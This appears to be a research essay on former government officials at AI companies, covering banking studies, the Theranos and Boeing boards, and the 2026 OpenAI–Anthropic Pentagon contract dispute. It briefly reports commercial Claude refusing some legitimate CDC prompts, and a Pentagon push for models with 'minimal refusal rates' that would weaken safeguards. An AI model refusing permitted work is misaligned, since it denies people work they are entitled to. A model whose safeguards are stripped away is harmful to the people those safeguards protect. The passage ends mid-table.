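Lim and colleagues counted directors as connected if they had worked for a regulator or had served one part-time while working in the private sector, usually on the board of a regional Federal Reserve Bank or on an advisory council. The part-time roles made up 86% of the connections, so most did not involve former regulators. Directors in these part-time roles are more like an AI executive who sits on a Pentagon advisory board than a retired general who joins OpenAI.

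Lim and colleagues also tested whether the connected directors helped their banks through expertise. Three federal agencies supervise American commercial banks under essentially the same rules. If directors had learned at the Federal Reserve how to get around the rules, that knowledge should have been useful whichever agency supervised their bank. But connections to the Federal Reserve were associated with risk-shifting only at the 107 banks whose main supervisor was the Federal Reserve, with no clear effect at banks under the other two agencies.

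This counts against technical expertise as the cause, and Lim and colleagues concluded that familiarity had made supervisors lenient. But it doesn't rule out knowledge specific to one regulator. A director might learn which kinds of loans the Federal Reserve's examiners tend to question, which would be little use at a bank examined by another agency. Shive and Forster also found effects only when a recruit came from an agency that regulated the firm, but took this as support for expertise. Both teams showed that the link to a firm's own regulator matters, but neither can fully separate knowing how an agency works from knowing the people who work there.

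The study could not run the same test in reverse because its sample included too few connections to the other agencies. None of the banks supervised by the FDIC had a director with a connection to the agency.

### The published version

The journal version, *Is the Fox Guarding the Henhouse?* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, 2019), makes a narrower claim. Lim and colleagues studied 411 banks and counted only part-time service to the Federal Reserve as a connection. They compared banks in the year they gained or lost a connected director with banks whose connections did not change. The journal version omits the earlier test involving different supervisors, and Lim and colleagues say they can't conclusively show cause and effect.

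They report that after a bank gained a connection, its leverage responded 6.1% less to risk and its gains from shifting risk rose by 17.3%. These percentages mean little because the equations let a bank's response to risk vary with its size, deposits, loans, board and other factors, and the baseline is the response of an imaginary bank for which all of these are zero. In a simpler version without those controls, the gain from one extra point of volatility more than doubled, from 27 to 59 cents per $100 of debt.

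The direction of the result is more consistent than its size, though there are exceptions. When Lim and colleagues added controls for the chief executive's age, education and pay, gaining a connection no longer had a clear effect on leverage. The effect on the value of the insurance shrank but did not disappear.

Lim and colleagues' best evidence that personal ties matter comes from the retirement of seven regional Federal Reserve presidents. These presidents left at or near the age limit, so banks had little influence over the timing. The study compared 26 banks with a director who had served alongside the departing president to 88 unconnected banks in the same regions. After the president left, the connected banks gained less from taking risk than they had before.

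Most of the drop came two years after the retirement, which seems late if a personal friendship had been protecting the bank. For two of the seven retirements, that second year was 2008 or 2009, during the financial crisis. The comparison with other banks in the region removes part of this problem, but the connected banks were larger and the crisis may have affected them differently.

An appendix to the published version reports the results for former regulators themselves. Gaining one as a director had no significant effect on risk-shifting, while losing one was associated with less of it. The 2016 paper had found that risk-shifting was at least as strong at banks with former regulators as at those with part-time advisers. None of these results deserves much weight. In the later study, banks gained a former regulator only about 20 times and lost one about ten times.

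### Whether the studies conflict

The two teams mostly studied different people, but both examined bankers who serve the Federal Reserve while running a bank. Their findings on this group don't contradict each other. Shive and Forster found that such service did not make firms safer, and Lim and colleagues found that it was associated with more risk-shifting.

The two studies also measured different risks. Shive and Forster measured swings in the share price, which matter to shareholders. Lim and colleagues found that these swings did not change when a bank gained a connection, although its lending and bad loans grew faster. They infer that the insurer, and ultimately taxpayers, took on the extra risk. Alternatively, the extra lending may have added too little risk for investors to notice. Either way, a steady share price doesn't prove that a bank is safe for people other than its shareholders.

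The fall in leverage that Shive and Forster found probably helped the public as well as shareholders. If a firm borrows less and its assets are no riskier, its creditors and insurers stand to lose less. So their study is reasonable evidence that firms that hire former regulators often become safer for outsiders too, though the firms may have planned the change before the hire.

A more recent study, *Banking on trust* (Cooper, 2024), found little effect in either direction. It compared banks whose managers sat on regional Federal Reserve boards in 2023 with similar banks whose managers did not, and their capital and leverage were much the same. Banks run by Federal Reserve directors did increase their holdings of bonds that they planned to keep until repayment, while the others reduced theirs. A bank doesn't have to record a loss on such bonds when their market price falls, so holding them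 can make the bank look healthier than it is.

Cooper concluded that the directorships did no apparent harm to the banks. However, Cooper studied only 70 banks over a short period and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Cooper also compared how much capital banks had, whereas Lim and colleagues examined how much banks' leverage changed as their assets became riskier. Cedar and Maple could have similar leverage in an ordinary year and still respond very differently to new risk.

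| Study | Who had the connection | What the study compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shive and Forster | Former regulators hired by financial firms | Share-price swings and leverage before and after the hire | Both fell |
| Lim and colleagues, 2016 | Mostly bankers serving regulators part-time | Response of leverage and insurance value to risk | Connected banks shifted more risk |
| Lim and colleagues, 2019 | Bankers serving the Federal Reserve part-time | The same, when a bank gained or lost a connection | Same direction, size uncertain |
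| Cooper | Bankers on Federal Reserve boards in 2023 | Levels of capital and leverage | Little difference |

Investors seem to value the part-time roles. According to Lim and colleagues, Adams found in *Good News for Some Banks* that banks' share prices rose when their managers joined a regional Federal Reserve board. The rise could reflect lenient supervision, useful information or just prestige.

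Shive and Forster's results are more relevant to AI companies because they concern people who left government for a company. But most former officials at AI companies did not come from an agency that supervises those companies. Driscoll ran an army that buys technology, and Nakasone ran an intelligence agency. Paul Christiano, who worked at the Commerce Department's AI center, is a closer match for a former bank examiner. If the banking pattern carries over, someone like Christiano would probably make a company more cautious than someone like Driscoll would, and would probably join a company that already wants to be more cautious.

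### Other directors and military chief executives

Lower risk isn't always the right goal. In *Banking on the Lawyers*, Guernsey, Masconale and colleagues found that banks with a lawyer on the board took more risk in ordinary times, took less during a crisis, and were worth more. They argue that lawyers question other directors' assumptions and explain specialists' findings to non-specialists. A former official could do the same for an AI company, for example by telling it that a use it had rejected was safer than it thought.

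Guernsey and colleagues also doubt that an outside lawyer could do this as well as a director. Directors attend the meetings, hear about problems earlier and share responsibility for the result, so colleagues are more likely to listen to them. This suggests that Nakasone has a better chance of changing a risk assessment at OpenAI than any member of Anthropic's advisory council has at Anthropic. But the study of lawyers has a selection problem, because banks were more likely to appoint a lawyer to the board when they were performing badly or faced more legal risk.

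Military experience might make people more careful even if they know nothing about regulation. In *Military CEOs* (2015), the economists Efraim Benmelech and Carola Frydman found that American companies run by chief executives who had served in the military invested less, were less likely to commit fraud, and did better when their industry was in trouble. Benmelech and Frydman used the fact that men born in some years were much more likely to serve than men born in others. Men don't choose their year of birth, so differences between these groups are less likely to come from the sort of person who volunteers.

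This is better evidence of cause and effect than most studies of former officials offer, but it applies only loosely to AI companies. Many of these chief executives served briefly when young, decades before they ran a company. A general who retires after 35 years has had a very different career, and usually joins an AI company as an adviser or director, not as its head. Investing less is also a sign of financial caution, but an honest and thrifty company can still release a dangerous model because it misjudged what the model could do.

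### Theranos and Boeing

The board of Theranos, a Silicon Valley company that sold blood tests, included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger; a former defense secretary, William Perry; two former senators; and James Mattis, a retired Marine general. In 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company's own device performed only a small share of its tests and that some employees doubted the device's accuracy. Theranos later voided two years of results from the device, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

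Most of these directors knew far more about diplomacy and defense than about laboratory testing. Shultz's grandson worked at the company and warned him that the tests were unreliable, but Shultz at first believed Holmes. The directors would also have found it hard to stop her, because she controlled nearly all the shareholders' votes.

Boeing's directors had a better chance of understanding their company's product. In 2018 they included Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, along with a former White House chief of staff, a former US trade representative and a former ambassador. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

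Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise safety, and in 2021 a Delaware judge allowed the main part of the case to proceed. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, did not discuss safety regularly and had no system for hearing about serious safety problems from inside the company. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, so no trial tested these claims.

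After the second crash, Boeing set up a safety committee and made Giambastiani its chairman. He had been a director for years and brought the same experience to the new role, but he now had a specific duty to ask about safety and a regular way of getting answers. An AI company that wants a former general to improve its risk assessments should probably give him both before something goes wrong.

These two cases show that prominent former officials do not reliably notice a dangerous product. They also suggest why directors can fail. Theranos's directors lacked the relevant knowledge and the votes, and Boeing's apparently lacked a system for hearing bad news.

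These cases can't show that former officials made either company less safe. We don't know what a board of engineers or doctors would have done in the same position, and Holmes might have deceived them too. The cases are also famous because something went wrong. If a retired admiral prevented a crash by persuading a company to add a second sensor, newspapers would not report it.

### Risk to the company and risk to others

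The Boeing crashes killed passengers and cost the company money, and shareholders sued over the financial loss. A company's risk assessment can cover either kind of harm, and the same advice may reduce one without reducing the other.

Suppose Alder, the imaginary company that sells image-recognition software to the Army, estimates a 1% chance each year that the software will mistake a civilian truck for a military one and get people killed. Lawsuits and lost sales would cost Alder $50 million, so its expected cost is $500,000 a year. Its retired general, who knows how the Army writes contracts, suggests wording that makes the Army responsible for most claims. This cuts Alder's loss from an accident to $5 million and its expected cost to $50,000 a year.

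Alder can truthfully record that its risk has fallen by 90%, but the people in the truck are in as much danger as before. Alder could now sell the software to ten times as many units before its expected cost returned to $500,000. Selling to that many would cause about ten times as many accidents if each unit brought the same danger. Cedar's shareholders similarly took more risk at the insurer's expense.

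The general could instead have told Alder that soldiers often use such software in dust and poor light, and recommended testing it in those conditions. That might have prevented some accidents, protecting civilians as well as the company. So when an adviser lowers a company's risk, we also need to know whether the advice made harm less likely or only changed who would pay for it.

The two risks overlap most when a failure that harms others also directly harms the company. If criminals steal a powerful model, for example, its developer loses valuable property and the public faces whatever the criminals do with it. Nakasone's cybersecurity experience is therefore most likely to help the public when he advises OpenAI on protecting its models. The overlap is much smaller for harms that are hard to trace or that fall on people who are unlikely to sue, such as civilians in a foreign war.

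Bank supervisors deal with this gap by requiring shareholders to put up more of their own money as a bank becomes riskier. AI companies face no close equivalent, so an adviser who finds a cheaper way to leave the risk with someone else faces fewer obstacles. Even in banking, Lim and colleagues found that this requirement seemed to work less well at connected banks.

None of these studies shows whether Nakasone, Christiano or anyone else has changed a particular risk assessment at an AI company. Job announcements don't show this either, because they describe what a person is supposed to do. Good evidence would be the draft from before the former official saw it, the official's comments, and the version the company used. If the official asked for a new test, a narrower release or a delay, and the final version included it, the advice probably made a difference to people outside the company.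 If only the contract terms changed, the advice probably protected only the company.

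## Effects on red lines: military contracts at OpenAI and Anthropic

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic had refused nearly the same wording unless its contract also banned mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. That afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Both companies had former defense and intelligence officials among their directors, staff or advisers, but they did not end up with similar contracts. This suggests that hiring such people is not enough to determine what a company refuses to do.

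### Which came first

OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, five months before Nakasone joined its board. Anthropic began to allow some intelligence work in July 2024, but still forbade customers to use Claude to develop weapons or mount cyberattacks, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A year later, the Pentagon's AI office announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025).

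| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Removes its general ban on military use | |
| June 2024 | Nakasone joins the board | |
| July 2024 | | Allows some intelligence work |
| Late 2024 | Partners with the defense company Anduril | |
| March 2025 | | Pentagon starts using Claude Gov |
| July 2025 | Pentagon agreement | Pentagon agreement |
| August 2025 | | Forms its advisory council |
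| Fall 2025 to February 2026 | | Offers to drop most limits on Pentagon use but keeps two |
| February 27, 2026 | Signs the classified agreement | Trump orders agencies to stop using its products |
| March 2, 2026 | Announces an amendment on surveillance | |
| March 3, 2026 | | Pentagon designates it a supply-chain risk |
| May 2026 | One of seven companies with new classified agreements | Left out |
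| August 27, 2026 | | District judge rules for Anthropic |
| September 25, 2026 | | Appeals court rules for the Pentagon |
| October 13, 2026 | | Asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| November 2, 2026 | Announces the hiring of Driscoll | |

At both companies, the first major policy change came before the best-known appointment, which is consistent with a selection effect. Driscoll was still Secretary of the Army when OpenAI signed the classified agreement. However, the table omits most salaried staff, and an existing employee could have argued for an early change.

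Google's case shows that a company can drop a red line without a national security council like Anthropic's. In 2018 Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) attributes the decision to a damaging internal fight. Google then pledged not to build AI for weapons, but withdrew the pledge in February 2025, five months before its Pentagon agreement. The comparison with Anthropic is imperfect because Google may have employed former officials in other jobs.

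Anthropic continued to loosen its own rules after 2024. By January 2026, its terms for Pentagon users allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The council includes a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA, who might have encouraged the change on cyber operations. But the order does not give the date of that change, and the earlier ban may have applied only to ordinary customers.

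The timing is clearer for the two limits that caused the dispute. Anthropic's Pentagon terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, so both bans are older than the council. Council members could have helped keep, weaken or explain these red lines, but they didn't create them.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to remove most of them. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every department contract for AI services.

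Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained his objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On surveillance, he argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, a government agency can buy location data that phone apps have collected. An analyst with a spreadsheet could use it to follow a few people, but an AI system might combine it with other records and describe the daily movements of millions. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose targets without human oversight, given the harm a mistake could cause.

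Neither argument required much knowledge of how the Pentagon works. Amodei told Michael that the proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave, and that the company wasn't questioning the department's expertise in running operations. A former official might instead have argued, for example, that officers on a busy night wouldn't have time to check the system's suggestions.

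The first argument for the Pentagon's position is accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses AI but can't remove Amodei. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), argued that a company can decline the government's business but can't reasonably become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Michael also raised a practical concern, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. An officer in the middle of an operation couldn't sensibly wait for that call. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for control over operations beyond its usage policy.

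Anthropic had a strong bargaining position. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026) explained that Anthropic was then the only company supplying AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official conceded that the military would find it hard to replace Claude quickly because the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses.

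Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the wording. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the military, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since he would have been calling the same company both a danger to national security and essential to it.

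Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, about an hour after Trump's order, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. But on March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The disagreement over wording may therefore have been fairly narrow by the end.

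### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI published part of its contract on February 28. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, lists three red lines. The company will not allow its technology to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system. The first two are essentially the limits Anthropic wanted, but OpenAI implemented them differently.

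| | Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon | OpenAI's agreement as of February 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | A ban on mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing laws and directives |
| Autonomous weapons | A ban on lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
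| Where the model runs | On systems that the Pentagon, its contractors or cloud providers control | Only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI runs |
| Whether the company can block a use | No | Yes, according to OpenAI |

OpenAI plans to use classifiers, programs that check requests and can block those that appear to cross a red line. It also said that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would stay involved, and that it would not install its models on "edge devices", meaning computers inside equipment such as drones. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on such a device.

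That last argument covers only part of the risk. A model in the cloud could still pick out targets and send them to a separate system that fires without a person checking. OpenAI's classifiers might catch this, but keeping the model in the cloud would not prevent it.

### Mulligan's case for relying on more than a contract

Katrina Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships, became one of the agreement's main public defenders. She was previously chief of staff to the Secretary of the Army (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Mulligan argued that usage policies "are not a guarantee of anything" on their own, and that a responsible company would also control where its model runs, build in technical safeguards and involve its own experts when the stakes are high.

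Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a model to identify everyone at a protest in Chicago and list their home addresses. Under Anthropic's terms, the analyst would break the contract, but Anthropic would probably never find out. Under OpenAI's arrangement, a classifier could block the request, and an OpenAI engineer with a security clearance might notice it and object.

The facts in Lin's order strongly support Mulligan on this point. Lin described Anthropic's restrictions as "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical way to enforce. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the scoring system could not block anything. Claude's training might still have led it to refuse some requests, though Anthropic had designed Claude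 Gov to refuse less often.

A further argument is that if the Pentagon were willing to break surveillance laws, it would probably be willing to break a contract with a software company too, so a separate ban would add little protection. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, made a related point when he said that people at Anthropic seemed to have had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff".

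But Anthropic was mainly worried about legal uses. A law-abiding customer can buy location data in bulk if no law forbids it, and only a separate ban would rule that out. Technical safeguards help here only if the company is allowed to block lawful requests. Mulligan was right that Anthropic's limits were hard to enforce, but this doesn't show that citing existing law would cover the same uses.

### What OpenAI's critics said

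Mulligan also said that writing current laws into the contract "protects against changes in law or policy that we can't anticipate". Charles Bullock, a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, disagreed about autonomous weapons, saying that the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it wants and that nothing in the published wording bound it permanently to the current one. He thought the contract did seem to hold the Pentagon to current interpretations of surveillance law, but cautioned that no one could judge the limits properly without the rest of the contract, which OpenAI has not published.

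The wording partly supports each of them. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, January 25, 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version. But the date appears in a sentence about testing, and the sentence that limits autonomous weapons mentions "Department policy" without a date. If Hegseth removed a requirement for human control in 2027, the Pentagon could argue that OpenAI's limit had shrunk too. Even the 2023 directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a review by senior officials before the military develops or fields most of them.

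Altman had described the limit more broadly than the published contract, which requires human control only where another rule already requires it. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026), he said the agreement reflected a principle of "human responsibility for the use of force".

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made a similar complaint about the whole agreement, criticizing his employer for accepting "all lawful purposes" and then adding "window dressing" to suggest further restrictions. This was a fair description of parts of the agreement, because a promise to obey the law adds little to a contract that already allows only lawful uses. It was less fair to the classifiers and the cloud-only rule, which could block a use even if the contract allows it.

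The classifiers may be weaker than they look, however. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that both sides cared so much about the wording because they believed an "all legal use" clause would bar a company from building a system that refuses lawful requests. If that belief is correct, the classifiers could enforce only the law. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safeguards, which would let it also block lawful uses that cross a red line. The published excerpt doesn't show which reading is correct.

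The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. A Justice Department lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement, and the Pentagon later said the phrase was not in any active contract. If OpenAI's account is true, the company resisted a request that would have undermined its safeguards. Mulligan or another former official may have contributed to that decision, but no one has said so.

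Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement in March. She argued that surveillance without court oversight and lethal weapons without human authorization deserved more deliberation than they got. Altman had already admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed". Kalinowski's resignation is strong evidence that a senior employee considered the process inadequate, but it isn't evidence of whether the safeguards would work.

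### The March 2 amendment

One gap in the agreement was data that the government buys. The contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance, but Mulligan said on the weekend after the signing that OpenAI couldn't protect against an agency "buying commercially available datasets". On March 2, OpenAI announced new wording that covered this case. The Pentagon accepted that the contract forbids "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased personal data. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

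The amendment brought OpenAI's surveillance limit much closer to the separate ban that Anthropic had wanted, but some of the wording is still loose. The system must not be "intentionally" used for domestic surveillance, which could still allow analysts to gather data about Americans while looking for someone else, and the ban is to be "consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI announced no change to the wording on autonomous weapons, so Bullock's objection still applies.

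The timing suggests that public criticism influenced the change more than any adviser did. Mulligan, the former official who spoke most about the agreement, had just defended the version without this protection. In the days around the amendment, some users switched to Claude, and critics covered the sidewalk outside OpenAI's offices with chalk graffiti. Many OpenAI employees had also signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal. Mulligan may still have helped negotiate the new wording, since her job was to deal with the Pentagon.

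The NSA, Nakasone's old agency, could not use the service, which is also slight evidence against the idea that former officials steer companies toward their old agencies.

### Former officials outside the two companies

Other former officials supported Anthropic. In early March, more than two dozen former defense and intelligence officials, academics and technology experts wrote to the congressional committees that oversee the military. The group included Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, and Donald Arthur, a retired vice admiral. They called the supply-chain designation an inappropriate use of executive power, according to Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon's Tactics*.

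They also wrote that Anthropic's two limits "are not fringe positions". They argued that a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons is consistent with the laws of war, and that a ban on mass domestic surveillance rests on the Fourth Amendment and a human rights treaty. Their letter is good evidence that people with long careers in defense and intelligence can favor strict limits. But we can't infer from it how common that view is, because people who agreed with Hegseth had less reason to write to Congress.

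More former officials took Anthropic's side in court. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Case* lists briefs from former heads of the military services, retired senior officers, former national security officials and Leon Panetta, who had led both the CIA and the Pentagon. AFPI says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case. Some of the former officials who backed Anthropic may have objected only to the government punishing an American company, without wanting the same red lines in every contract. OpenAI also opposed the designation, even though it had accepted the Pentagon's wording.

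Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI policy, also joined a brief supporting Anthropic in March, before OpenAI hired him. His case suggests that former officials do not always support the administration they served.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws to exclude it. In California, Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing them and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

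On September 25, the appeals court in Washington reached nearly the opposite result under the other law, upholding the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to exclude Anthropic after the company refused to let its products be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

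Lin had found that Anthropic could not shut down a model it had already delivered. That finding doesn't fully answer Katsas, because a model can refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

But other suppliers pose the same danger. OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers, so it has more power to interrupt a military user than Anthropic had. Mowshowitz also noted that the Pentagon had publicly demanded unrestricted lawful use and then accepted technical restrictions from OpenAI. The Pentagon may have objected less to limits than to a company writing its own rules for the military.

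On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that Panetta and other former officials supported the request. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the court agrees to rehear the case.

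According to the German broadcaster DW, the Pentagon signed agreements in May for its classified networks with seven other suppliers: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection. At least one of them said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, so OpenAI may not be the only one with some limit. As of September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

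A separate ban now looks expensive. Anthropic gave Lin evidence that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government did not rebut it. Any adviser at another AI company, whether or not they have worked in government, now has a good commercial reason to recommend limits that only repeat existing law.

### Whether former officials made the difference

Since both companies had former officials, their presence alone can't explain why the contracts differed. The officials' roles might explain part of it. At OpenAI, Mulligan led the team that deals with the Pentagon and Nakasone has a vote on the board, while Anthropic's council could only advise. Perhaps former officials make a company more accommodating to the Pentagon when they have power within it.

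Two companies are too few to test that idea, and they differed in many other ways. Amodei had written publicly for months about the dangers of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic had already delivered models that it couldn't monitor, so it depended more on its contract. OpenAI could still design its classified service from the beginning. It also signed on the day the government punished Anthropic, when the consequences of refusing were obvious.

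Former officials may have more effect on the form of a limit than on whether a company has one. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they oppose mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but they disagreed about whether to rely on existing law or add a separate prohibition. Mulligan relied partly on existing law. The former officials who wrote to Congress also cited law in defending Anthropic's limits, and asked Congress to set clear policies on both uses. People who have spent their careers in government may tend to think that limits on the military belong in law.

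This is plausible, but it isn't needed to explain OpenAI's choice. Hegseth had demanded "any lawful use" from every supplier, so OpenAI would have faced the same demand without Mulligan. Altman has never held a government post, and he defended the agreement on similar grounds, saying that elected leaders should have more power than AI companies.

How a limit is written can also affect whether it restricts anything. Before March 2, OpenAI's contract cited surveillance law but did not mention data that agencies buy. If buying and analyzing such data was legal, the contract may not have limited it. An adviser who persuades a company to replace a separate ban with a reference to existing law removes the red line for every harmful use that the law allows.

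Any advice Anthropic's council gave on the dispute does not appear to be public. In Lin's account, Amodei and Sarah Heck, the head of policy, represented Anthropic in the negotiations. The council may have urged them to hold firm or to compromise, or they may not have consulted it. The most useful record would be any advice the council gave between fall 2025 and February 2026, when Anthropic was deciding which restrictions to give up and which two to keep.

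## Effects on disclosure: what companies and governments reveal

OpenAI and Anthropic argued with the Pentagon over contract wording that few outsiders have read. A former official who spent years handling classified documents might make a company more open, because she knows it can publish more than its lawyers think, or more secretive, because she is used to publishing nothing. The company also decides how much to reveal about her, such as her pay and whether she has other clients. It could be open about its advisers and secretive about its contracts, or the reverse, so evidence about one kind of disclosure isn't enough to judge the other.

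### Accounting in politically connected companies

The most direct evidence on whether politically connected companies disclose less about their business comes from accounting. *The quality of accounting information in politically connected firms* (Chaney, Faccio and Parsley, 2010) compares 4,954 non-financial companies in 19 countries. It classes 209 of them as connected, meaning that a top officer or a shareholder with at least 10% of the votes was a member of parliament, a minister or a head of state, or had close ties to a politician or party.

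They judged each company's accounts by its accruals, the entries that make reported profit differ from cash received. For each year they calculated

A = ΔCA − ΔCash − ΔCL + ΔSTD

where Δ means the change over the year, CA is current assets (including unpaid customer bills), CL is current liabilities and STD is short-term debt. Suppose a software company with $100 million in assets delivers a $10 million system in December, and the customer pays in February. If nothing else changes, A is $10 million, or 10% of assets.

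Chaney and colleagues then predicted each company's accruals from its size, sales growth, past profits and industry, and from the state of the economy. If they predicted 6% for the software company, the other 4% would be its "discretionary" accruals, which partly reflect managers' judgment. They measured poor accounting by how much this figure varied over five years (its standard deviation). A company with 4% every year would score 0, the best possible, because investors can learn to correct for a steady gap. One with 5%, −5%, 5%, −5% and 0% would score 5. The measure would therefore miss a company that exaggerated its profits by the same amount every year.

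The average score was 5.2. Connected companies scored about 0.65 points, or 12%, worse than similar unconnected ones. In a ten-year version, the difference was about 14%, although the paper also gives it as 12%. The gap remained whichever country Chaney and colleagues left out, but it was no longer statistically significant without Japan or without Britain. It was also less consistent when they measured the typical size of discretionary accruals instead of their variability.

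Companies that already have poor-quality accounts might seek political protection. Chaney and colleagues found no sign of this, but they could test only 74 companies that gained a connection. They also found that unconnected companies with poor-quality accounts paid more to borrow, while connected ones did not. Managers of connected companies may therefore take less care over their accounts. The study couldn't test whether some were deliberately hiding the benefits of their connections.

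This finding applies only loosely to AI companies. Only 13 of the connected companies were American, and the definition of a connection centers on politicians and large shareholders, not retired generals who give advice. But something similar could happen in AI, because a company may face less pressure to explain its models publicly if its biggest government customer can question its engineers in private.

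Later studies of connected companies have had mixed results. Hope and colleagues (2020) also found less transparency, but Batta and colleagues (2014) and Jennings and colleagues (2021) found that connected companies reported more conservatively, which generally means recognizing losses sooner than gains.

Research on the SEC, which reviews public companies' filings, is no clearer. Correia (2014) found that the SEC enforced its rules more leniently against politically connected companies. Heese and colleagues (2017) found that it was more likely to send such companies comment letters, in which its staff question something in a filing. Both results concern how the SEC treats companies, so they don't show whether a former SEC lawyer makes her new employer's filings clearer or vaguer. She could do either, since she knows which omissions the staff tend to notice.

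### What outsiders can check in OpenAI's contract

OpenAI has published a few paragraphs of its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. According to Kahn, the company says government rules bar it from publishing the whole contract because the contract is for a classified system. This is a good reason to withhold some of the contract, but probably not everything OpenAI has left out.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The news site obtained the pages by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The Pentagon blacked out many passages but released some text that OpenAI hadn't published, including a clause about sending the company's engineers to "warfighting support settings". It cited corporate confidentiality as well as military secrecy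 for some of the deletions, so classification rules don't explain all of them.

An outsider can check only part of what OpenAI has said about the agreement:

| What OpenAI has said | What outsiders can see | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
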